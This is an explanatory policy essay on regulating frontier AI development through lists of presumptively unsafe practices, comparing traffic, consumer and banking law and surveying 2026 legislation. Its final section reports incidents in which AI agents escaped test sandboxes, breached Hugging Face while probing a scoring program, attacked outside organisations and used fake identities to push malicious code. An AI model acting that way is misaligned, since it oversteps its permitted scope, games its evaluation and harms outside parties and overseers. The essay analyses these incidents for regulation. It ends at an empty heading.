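# Lists of presumptively unsafe practices in frontier AI development

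## What a list of presumptively unsafe practices is

A list of presumptively unsafe practices is a regulatory tool for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies train. A public authority names particular ways of developing or deploying these models and treats each as unsafe unless the developer shows otherwise.

Each entry on the list names a *listed practice*. The law presumes that a listed practice is unsafe, and this *presumption of unsafety* stands until the developer rebuts it. The law also imposes a *general duty*, an open-ended obligation such as a duty to develop safely, which also covers practices not on the list. Without the general duty, a developer could read the list as permission for everything else. If developers could not rebut the presumption, the list would be a set of *flat bans*, prohibitions that apply regardless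 of the evidence in a particular case.

### An everyday example: speed limits

California's traffic law already has this structure. The general duty is the "basic speed law", section 22350 of the California Code, which forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" given the weather, visibility, traffic and road. That law contains no numbers, but a list of limits does. The City of Fullerton's *Vehicle Speeds* page includes some of them, such as 25 mph in residential districts and 15 mph in alleys. Lawyers call these limits *prima facie*, Latin for "at first sight".

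California's *Vehicle Code section 22351* sets out the legal effect of prima facie speed limits. Someone who drives at 32 mph on a 25 mph street has broken the law unless he "establishes by competent evidence" that the speed was safe at that time and place, perhaps because it was five in the morning and the road was dry and empty. Someone who drives at 24 mph through fog past a crowd may also have broken the law, but the other side has to prove it clearly. California also bans some speeds outright. Fullerton's page lists the 55 mph maximum for urban areas separately from the prima facie limits.

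An AI counterpart to the 25 mph limit could be a presumption that it is unsafe to train tool-using agents with a live internet connection. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. During training it attempts tasks repeatedly, and with a live connection any attempt can affect other people's computers. If a regulator listed this practice, a developer who wanted to go ahead would need a *rebuttal*, the evidence and argument that overcome the presumption in a particular case. The rebuttal might take the form of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. If another developer cut the internet connection but gave the agent full access to the company's own payroll system, the listing would not cover that practice, but the general duty would still apply.

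An AI regulator would probably not want to copy one feature of the traffic law. Section 22351 makes any speed under the limit lawful unless someone clearly proves otherwise. This is reasonable for speed, which is a single number that is either over the limit or not. But AI practices do not lie on a single scale, and a practice may be missing from the list only because nobody had tried it when the regulator wrote it.

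### Practices, capabilities and developers

A rule about a practice concerns how a developer trains, tests, uses or releases a model. This includes *internal deployment*, a developer's own use of a model for real work, before or without public release. A rule about a capability concerns what the model can do. The American AI Security Act, a House bill that MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes, is mostly about capabilities. Under the bill, the National Security Agency would check models before release for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

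Lawmakers can also regulate the developer as an entity. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, so far only a framework, would do this with a system modeled on bank supervision. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would decide whether to charter any AI developer valued at $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would decide for smaller ones.

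The choice matters because each kind of rule misses some risks. A model can do far more harm on the open internet than in a sealed test environment, even though its capabilities are the same, and a rule based only on capabilities doesn't account for that difference. If a model is dangerous however carefully its developer handles it, a rule based only on practices won't address the danger. Practice rules can take effect earlier, however. A developer often learns what a model can do only after training it, but has to decide beforehand whether to connect the training environment to the internet, so a rule about the connection can apply before anything has gone wrong.

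In practice a list would need both coverage thresholds and practice thresholds. A *coverage threshold* sets the size or capability at which a developer or model falls under the list, so that a student who adjusts a small model at home does not have to file a safety case. A *practice threshold* sets the scale or condition at which an activity becomes a listed practice. In the internet example, it might depend on how many agents run at once, or on whether they reach live websites or only stored copies.

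### Who has to prove what

"The developer must show otherwise" can mean that the developer bears either of two burdens. The *burden of production* is the duty to put forward enough evidence for a question to be considered. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and a developer who bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Suppose a developer submits its containment tests and monitoring plans for training agents with a live connection, the regulator's experts find weaknesses, and nobody can tell which side has the stronger case. If the developer had only the burden of production, it met that burden by submitting serious evidence, and the training goes ahead. If it had the burden of persuasion, the training stops. Evidence about new practices will often be thin, so the choice of who bears the burden of persuasion may settle many cases by itself. That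 choice is a decision about *error costs*, the losses from stopping safe activity and from letting unsafe activity proceed.

### What the law requires now

The question became pressing in 2026 because several serious incidents happened during training and testing, before release. In July, for instance, an OpenAI agent breached the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation that used an unreleased model (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). A rule that applies only from release would not cover such an incident.

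Frontier developers already have legal duties. The main American statute in force is California's SB 53. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises it for laboratory staff. The law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps used to measure training. Covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year have stricter duties. They must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess catastrophic risk, work with third parties and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They must then follow their own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

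The developer writes much of the rule it must later follow. For example, if a company's framework makes no commitment about internet access during training, the company can allow it without violating the framework.

SB 53 does cover some activity before release. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, quarterly by default, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One type of reportable incident is a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls, though Kodama and Chen note that behaviour in a test designed to provoke deception does not count. These requirements inform the state about risks and accidents, but they don't establish in advance whether a particular way of training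 is acceptable.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53 but has more detailed frameworks and a 72-hour reporting window. Illinois' SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to a November 2026 survey by Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. Mandatory third-party evaluation was added to both the California and New York bills and later removed, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine frameworks that runs to June 2026. The comparison finds that the frameworks share four duties: write a safety protocol, publish it, assess risks and mitigate them. These duties require developers to have a process, but that process can permit almost any practice.

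The European Union's AI Act covers more models. Its safety requirements apply to any company that has trained a model with at least 10^25 operations and deployed it in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. These requirements include model evaluation, adversarial testing, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. A Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta declined to sign, so it has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". That places a burden of proof on the developer, but for the Act's requirements as a whole rather than for any particular practice.

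How far any of this applies to research before a model goes on the market is disputed. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Stijn Huijts of Geradin Partners argued in September 2026 that internal research models and pre-market testing therefore generally fall outside the Act, and that incidents in controlled test environments may not be covered. He adds that the EU's Digital Services Act would be of limited help where the model is an internal system and not part of a regulated online service.

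Some material counts against Huijts's reading. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines under which companies that have not signed the Code may face more requests for information and model access "throughout the entire model lifecycle". The Code also commits signatories to guard against a model copying its own weights out of the company, possibly with stricter measures as development advances. But the guideline concerns providers of models that the Act already covers, so it cannot by itself extend the Act to a model outside the definition. There is a fair argument that some duties reach back into the development of a model that the company later sells in Europe, but Huijts's reading looks stronger for a model that never leaves the laboratory.

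### Voluntary arrangements and OpenAI's blueprint

The US federal government relies on voluntary measures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate models before release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance under that framework.

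In September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord is also voluntary, and its main measures include internal and external auditors who assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House's SI Force has since given developers until 31 December to hire external auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the Accord but argued that even one company retreating from its voluntary commitments would endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

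OpenAI has proposed firmer requirements, mostly for the release of models. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law dated 2 June, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend mitigations but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Companies would report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", which seems to exclude accidents in training or in-house testing. Periodic outside assessments would cover "highly capable internal deployments", giving officials information about them but no power to stop them. The federal framework would also displace state laws on the same risks.

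In a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) points out that the evaluation requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up. The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although several of its duties depend on the term. Khan worries more that Congress could displace state law before anyone had built the evaluation methods, leaving a period with neither. Anthropic published a framework eight days later that would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail testing.

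### Whether such a list exists anywhere

As of 4 December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have enacted a list of presumptively unsafe AI development practices, and published accounts of the leading US bills do not describe one. Several of those proposals are still outlines or discussion drafts, so their terms may change.

| Proposal | What it regulates | Main legal tool | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
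| SAFE AI Act | Models before internal or external deployment; pace of development | Government safety standards, power to block release | Hashim and colleagues |
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models | Approval before release | Hashim and colleagues |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Advanced models | Independent evaluation, power to block dangerous models | Hashim and colleagues |
| American AI Security Act | Dangerous capabilities | Security review before release | MeriTalk |
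| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems offered to third parties | Orders to slow or shut down | Broadband Breakfast |
| National AI Charter Act | Companies | Federal charter | Broadband Breakfast |

Several proposals each contain part of the instrument. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a general duty. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill would have required safety protocols before training began and prohibited the release or use of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Senate negotiators returned to the idea with a duty of care for AI firms, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want an outright ban on "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

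The AI Kill Switch Act shows how easily a bill can miss the development stage. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test. But the bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave).

Amodei's legislative proposal of 30 November comes closer to naming a practice. It would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones. As reported, the delay is fixed, whereas a list of presumptively unsafe practices would let a developer show that earlier use was safe.

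The SAFE AI Act may come closest. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), co-sponsor Celeste Maloy argues that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use. The discussion draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would let CAISI require developers to stay within limits on capability growth or development inputs, and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Those rules would govern practices, so CAISI could perhaps use this power to write a presumptive list. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

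## Choosing the legal effect of listing a practice

A regulator can publish a list of presumptively unsafe practices if a legislature has authorized it to. Consumer law in the European Union has used similar lists since 1993. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis by Mark and Scher, concludes that no agency in the United States can restrict frontier AI development in general. Congress would therefore have to pass a new statute, which would also need to specify what happens to a developer whose plans match an entry on the list.

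### Four possible effects

Suppose the regulator has listed the training of tool-using agents with a live internet connection, and a developer wants to do it. The table shows four effects the listing could have, from weakest to strongest.

| Effect of listing | Who acts first | Who has to prove what | What happens during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published guidance | The regulator, if it learns of the training | The regulator proves a breach of the general duty | Training goes on |
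| Duty to notify | The developer, by filing a notice | The regulator proves that the plan is unsafe | Training waits for a fixed period, then starts unless the regulator objects |
| Presumption until rebutted | The developer, by filing a rebuttal | The developer proves that the plan is safe enough | Training does not start |
| Flat ban | The regulator, if the developer breaks the ban | The regulator proves that the activity falls within the entry | There is no wait, because only a change in the law would help |

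Guidance is quick to publish, and if the agents damaged someone's servers, the developer might have to explain in court why it had ignored a public warning. But the regulator may not hear about the training until the damage has happened.

A duty to notify solves that problem, but if the regulator has too few experts, most of the waiting periods will run out before anyone has read the filings properly.

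Under a presumption, delay hurts the developer, which then has good reason to file early and in detail. The regulator has much less reason to hurry, so the statute should set a deadline and specify what happens if the regulator misses it. OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, for instance, would let a developer release a model if CAISI ran out of time. With that default, a presumption would become a duty to notify whenever the regulator fell behind.

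California's speed limits use a presumption that doesn't make drivers wait for permission. A driver can defend his speed afterward if the police stop him. Agents on the live internet could damage other people's computers before the developer has to defend running them, so here it makes more sense for the presumption to stop the developer from starting.

Under a flat ban, the parties can argue only about whether the entry covers the activity, for example whether a stored copy of a website counts as a live connection.

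### Rules, principles and where a list fits

Choosing among these effects partly means choosing how specific the law should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out the options for frontier AI. The law can state a broad principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", or a specific rule, such as a requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but companies are less certain what they require, and enforcing them costs more.

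Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers comply, and urgently building up the regulators' own expertise. Over time, as good practice emerges, the law should probably become more rule-based. They make seven assumptions:

1. Nobody understands the risks well, and the risks change quickly.
2. Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
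3. Frontier developers are best placed to invent better ones.
4. Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
5. Regulators have limited expertise and information.
6. Regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
7. Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Events in 2025 and 2026 have made the assumptions about risk and incentives more plausible. The Hugging Face breach showed that even an internal evaluation can harm another company, and Anthropic's chief executive has warned that it would be dangerous for even one company to retreat from its voluntary commitments.

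Safety practices have matured since 2024, though perhaps not by much. California's law and the EU's Code of Practice have pushed developers to write down how they assess and reduce risk, but these requirements are mostly procedural. Regulators also know more now because of CAISI's evaluation agreements and the summaries California receives, though Khan's doubts about CAISI's staffing apply here too.

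Little has happened to challenge the view that developers are best placed to invent safety measures. The claim that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write rules is still largely untested, because none of the American statutes described so far requires a regulator to rule on a safety case before training starts. The big developers can withstand legal uncertainty, but they may not accept it. Elon Musk's xAI has sued Colorado, partly on the ground that the state's AI law is too vague (Cahill, 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*).

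The argument for starting with principles still mostly holds, but it's weaker for practices that have already gone wrong in public. Schuett and colleagues say that more rules might be better if three conditions all hold: adequate safety measures exist and policymakers can put them into words, people outside the frontier companies can innovate on safety about as well as those inside, and legal certainty is a main goal. In 2024, they did not think these conditions were generally met, though they thought some subjects were ready for specific rules, such as what information developers should report.

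A presumptive list sits between rules and principles. Each entry is as specific as a rule, so a developer can tell whether its plan is on the list. If it is, the developer must meet a broader principle by showing that its own way of carrying out the practice is safe enough. The regulator needs to know that the practice is risky enough to call for an explanation, and it has to be able to judge the explanation, which Schuett and colleagues consider significantly easier than specifying the right practice, such as the best way to contain an agent. A developer that invents better containment can also offer it as evidence straight away, whereas under a detailed rule it might have to wait for the rule to change.

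### Black lists and grey lists in consumer law

Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term in a consumer contract is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. An annex gives an "indicative and non-exhaustive" list of terms that may be unfair, such as one that lets the business change the contract on its own without a valid reason stated in it.

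This annex has little legal force of its own and works much like published guidance. In a 2002 case about Sweden, the EU's Court of Justice held that a term on the list is not necessarily unfair and that a term missing from it may still be unfair. The court also accepted that Sweden had put the list only in the preparatory papers for its statute, not in the statute itself.

The Dutch Civil Code gives its lists more force. Article 6:236, the "black list", names standard terms that are always unreasonable in a consumer contract, such as one that completely removes the customer's right to demand what the business promised. Article 6:237, the "grey list", names terms that the law presumes unreasonable, such as one that frees the business from a legal duty to pay damages. A business can rebut this presumption by showing that the term is reasonable in the circumstances. Customers can also use the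 general test in Article 6:233 to challenge a term that is on neither list.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers how businesses advertise and sell. Its annex lists practices that are unfair "in all circumstances" throughout the EU, such as displaying a quality mark without authorisation. Authorities can act against other practices only if they show that the practice is unfair in the particular case. In 2009 the Court of Justice held that Belgium could not add a general ban on combined offers (selling products as a bundle), because the annex is a complete list of the practices that count as unfair without a case-by-case assessment.

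An AI regulator could copy the Dutch split, for example by grey-listing the training of agents with a live connection and black-listing such training when the developer keeps no record of what the agents did. However, consumer law is a weaker precedent for making the developer wait. A grey-listed term stays in the contract until somebody challenges it, and the court can then cancel it, usually without lasting harm, whereas a court cannot undo an agent's break-in to somebody else's servers.

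### "Unsafe or unsound practice" in American banking

American banking law gives regulators power over any "unsafe or unsound practice", but the statute neither defines the phrase nor lists examples. Some courts have relied on a 1966 statement to Congress by John Horne, then chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board. Horne described conduct "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" that, if continued, could cause abnormal risk, loss or damage to the institution, its shareholders or the insurance funds (Federal Register, 2026). In 1978 a federal appeals court held that Congress had clearly meant to leave the "progressive definition and eradication" of such practices to the regulators.

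Bank examiners write up unsafe or unsound practices in examination reports and supervisory letters. Regulators sometimes use these findings later as the record for formal action. The regulator can order a bank to stop, fine it for each day the practice continues or, in the extreme case, have its deposit insurance ended. In terms of the four effects, the regulator acts first and has to show that the practice is unsafe or unsound. The bank can normally continue the practice until the proceedings end, but a temporary order can stop it if the harm would come sooner.

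In October 2025 two of the regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Treasury's Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), proposed a definition. After receiving 36 comments, they adopted it with its wording almost unchanged, in a rule that took effect on 2 November 2026. To be unsafe, a practice must still depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if it continues, be likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. This is a stricter test than Horne's, which referred to *possible* consequences.

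Several commenters thought the threshold of "likely" harm was too high. They argued that by the time serious harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent, and that regulators would miss low-probability, high-impact risks. The agencies kept the word "likely" and declined to attach a percentage to it. They noted that examiners can issue a lesser finding, a "matter requiring attention", at a lower probability of harm. They believe this standard could have caught the interest-rate risk at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023.

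One commenter asked the OCC and FDIC to publish a list of the accepted standards of prudence, and another asked for a rebuttable presumption about when a bank is meeting them. The agencies refused both requests and left the matter to examiners' judgment, "based on objective facts and sound reasoning". They also kept the right to find that a widespread practice is imprudent. An AI regulator would need the same right, because there are so few frontier developers that all of them could share a dangerous practice. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

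Bank regulators have policed unsafe practices for decades without a list, but they had examiners to inspect the banks and a body of accepted practice to measure them against. A new AI regulator would start with much less of both, which is a reason to list some practices. It should also avoid the 2026 definition's focus on harm to the bank itself, which mostly leaves wider risk to the financial system as a separate subject. Unsafe practices in AI development can harm other companies, as happened when the OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face.

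### The case for flat bans

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, wants some things forbidden outright. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes an independent American agency that would license training runs above 10^25 operations, large data centres and applications built on licensed models. The agency would also enforce four prohibitions, even on models too small to need a licence:

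- AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks
- "unbounded" AI, meaning systems without a safety case for their capabilities of concern
- AI that escapes its designated environment, or that reaches outside systems in a way the regulator considers unsafe, even with authorisation
- AI that improves or develops other AI systems

In an international version of the paper, ControlAI adds that the regulator could withdraw a developer's licences, delete its systems and pursue it criminally.

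The argument for a flat ban starts from the size of the possible harm. ControlAI cites warnings from company heads and Nobel laureates that AI could cause human extinction. Any procedure that lets developers rebut a presumption will sometimes accept a bad rebuttal, which is unacceptable if a single mistake could be fatal. A flat ban also spares the regulator from arguing about safety with companies that employ many of the leading experts.

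Only two of the four prohibitions are unconditional, though. The prohibition on unbounded AI stops applying once the developer has a safety case, so it works much like a presumption of unsafety. (The American version contains a stray negative. Read literally, it allows only systems for which nobody can make a safety case.) Whether the prohibition on escaping the environment covers an authorised connection depends on the regulator's view of that connection, so a developer that wanted to train agents on the live internet couldn't tell from the text whether that was lawful.

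A ban on AI that improves AI would cover even harmless uses of models to write code, sort training data and grade other models' answers. A ban on surpassing human intelligence would be hard to apply because there is no agreed way to measure when a model has done so, and a developer might find out only after training. Flat bans also give developers no reason to work out how to do something safely, since evidence of safety would not exempt them.

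These objections are to the wording and breadth of the bans more than to banning itself. If the extinction warnings are right, it may be worth losing much harmless activity to prevent the dangerous kind. A flat ban seems best suited to practices that no realistic evidence could justify, and to cases where the regulator could not reliably tell a good rebuttal from a bad one. Legislators seem to find it hard to keep a ban unconditional, and even the EU's new prohibition on AI systems that generate intimate imagery has conditions.

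### Would practices off the list look safe?

Once a regulator has published a list, developers may treat everything else as allowed. The statute can ensure that unlisted practices are not automatically lawful by stating that the list is not complete and keeping the general duty in force, as the consumer directives do.

A list's effect on attention is harder to control. A compliance team with limited time will check the list first, and so will an inspector. The banking agencies wrote their 2026 definition partly to focus examiners on material financial risks. Critics replied that banks might then improve their financial results at the expense of their controls. A list of AI practices would focus attention in the same way, whether or not the regulator intended it. The regulator could counter this by bringing some early cases against unlisted practices, to show developers that it will enforce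 the general duty.

### Do regulators know enough to write a list?

The 2026 banking rule supports the sceptics. If agencies with many decades of experience will not write down what prudent banking is, a new AI agency seems unlikely to do better. But the commenters had asked for a list of the standards a prudent bank meets, which would be long and vary with each bank's size and business. A list of presumptively unsafe practices can be short. After July 2026, a regulator needs little special expertise to see that agents with a route to outside computers can do damage during a test.

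According to Schuett and colleagues, American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules written by the regulator's own experts, and principles were added later. This approach depended on having experts in-house. For AI, they recommend starting with principles and adding rules later.

Mistaken listings also do less harm under a presumption than under a flat ban. If the regulator lists a harmless practice, developers lose the time it takes to file a rebuttal and get an answer, but they can still go ahead in the end. However, the regulator still needs enough knowledge to judge the rebuttals. A regulator that can't tell a good safety case from a bad one will tend to approve nearly everything or nearly nothing, which turns the presumption into a formality or a ban.

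### Obstacles in American law

Under the *major questions doctrine*, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of major economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's plan to shift electricity generation away from coal because Congress had not clearly authorised it. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of its statute. Mark and Scher have no doubt that an approval system for AI would raise a major question.

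Existing powers are insufficient. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, can write standards but cannot penalise anyone for ignoring them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, but Congress wrote that law to secure supplies for national defence, and Mark and Scher think relying on it carries too high a risk of losing in court. A new statute would have to make clear that the agency may restrict how developers train and use models, as the draft SAFE AI Act might do, but it would not have to name every practice.

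Rulemaking can also be slow. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment 30 to 60 days (or 180 for a complex rule) and a second review another 90. The total can reach 240 days, or 360 for a complex rule, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. The agency needs a further approval if it also wants to put the same questions to ten or more companies. Mark and Scher list steps for that approval that add up to 208 days, followed by a final review of 60 days. They want Congress to write exemptions into the statute.

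Developers will also say that they had no *fair notice*. The Constitution's due process guarantee requires a law to make reasonably clear what it forbids. Cahill reports that xAI, in its complaint against Colorado, argues that the state left key terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" for the attorney general to define in later rulemaking. xAI also made a vagueness claim against a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge found too little in the record to say that the claim was likely to succeed, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

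A list helps give developers fair notice, because "do not train agents with a live internet connection unless we have accepted your rebuttal" is far clearer than "develop safely". The general duty to develop safely is more open to challenge for lack of fair notice. To reduce that risk, the regulator could first order developers to stop an unlisted practice and fine only those that continue.

Free speech may be the most serious objection, and its strength depends heavily on what an entry covers. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that researchers write and discuss, but probably not model weights, which nobody reads. Research publications have strong protection. An entry that stopped researchers from publishing a training method would be a *prior restraint*, a ban on speech before it happens, and the government would have to show that publication would surely cause direct,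 immediate and irreparable damage. It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. A district judge blocked a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published the secret.

Listing live internet connections is easier to defend in court, because it restricts what the agents can do to other computers. Courts have been fairly willing to uphold limits on what software does, including restrictions on code that helps people make untraceable guns. A regulator that wanted to reduce the legal risk would therefore list activities such as running, connecting and deploying models, but not papers or lectures.

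Presumptions still pose a particular difficulty under free speech law. When a licensing system restricts speech, courts normally require clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and they require the government to justify a refusal. If a court decided that a listed practice was protected speech, the regulator might not be able to leave the burden of persuasion on the developer. Courts do not insist on these safeguards when a restriction has nothing to do with the content of the speech, as seems true of a rule about network access. As a fallback, the statute could provide that where speech is at stake, the developer need only produce serious evidence, after which the regulator must prove its case. A flat ban would not avoid the problem. Mark and Scher think outright prohibitions on development are riskier than approval systems because they come closer to the kind of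 prior restraint that courts almost never allow.

Weaker legal effects can also be challenged, and Lawfare notes that laws requiring AI companies to publish information can face First Amendment scrutiny. In the California case, the judge treated the disclosures as commercial speech and concluded that the training-data law probably did not violate the First Amendment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). But the judge also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, Chambers reports. The company, now called SpaceXAI, has appealed, and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling in its favour could undermine the transparency duties in SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act. A duty to notify a regulator in confidence might survive such a ruling more easily than a duty to publish, since the developer would not have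 to address the public.

Minnesota's flat ban on "nudification" tools, which generate realistic nude images of people, is also being challenged in court. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that xAI sued in July 2026, arguing that the law covers too much protected speech. The judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The decision did little to settle whether the ban is constitutional, and xAI has appealed.

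A state that published its own list might also face the federal government in court. The Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force for litigation over AI, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Its complaint in Colorado is about racial and other discrimination, so the department would need a different argument against a list of unsafe training practices.

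## Training and testing practices that could be listed

A regulator would probably start a list with practices that have already caused accidents. In training and testing, the accidents of 2026 mostly involved agents that could reach computers outside the test. Experiments and developers' statements suggest three more candidates: continuing to train a model on tasks that reward cheating, training on a model's written reasoning, and starting a large training run before reviewing its risks.

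### Live internet access and weak isolation

Developers usually train and test agents in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. They sometimes connect the sandbox to the internet so that the agent can download tools, or so that testers can see what it could do with a real attacker's resources. They also sometimes leave a gap by accident in a sandbox they meant to keep closed.

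The Hugging Face breach of 11 to 13 July 2026 came from a supposedly closed sandbox in which OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been running. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

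On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 and two of its other models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff had misconfigured, the earliest in April. Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, when a frontier model connected to the internet without permission. The company then paused training for the rest of the month, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

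The most useful public record is the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models tried to solve a challenge on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity, to measure everything the models could do.

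In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unrequested actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent also left behind accounts and materials that later agents found and used. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

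Two models took all 19 actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. The danger of an open connection therefore seems to depend heavily on which model is using it. But 9 in 43 isn't a reliable rate for Mythos 5, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort and some later agents built on what an earlier one had left.

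AISI's choices contributed too. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look as if the agents could complete the task only by going beyond its intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. Still, some agents behaved this way even when their instructions were correct. AISI can't yet say how far the agents treated the outside world as part of a fictional test.

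It is hard to believe that the Hugging Face incident was a publicity stunt, because the victim disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew the cause. AISI has no models to sell, so it would have little reason to stage one. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were meant to show off powerful models.

In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carries out similar unsanctioned attacks more often than the company's earlier models. With the classifiers off, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). All of these attacks were simulated, which weakens the argument that evaluators need the live internet to find out whether a model would misuse it.

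### What developers and governments changed

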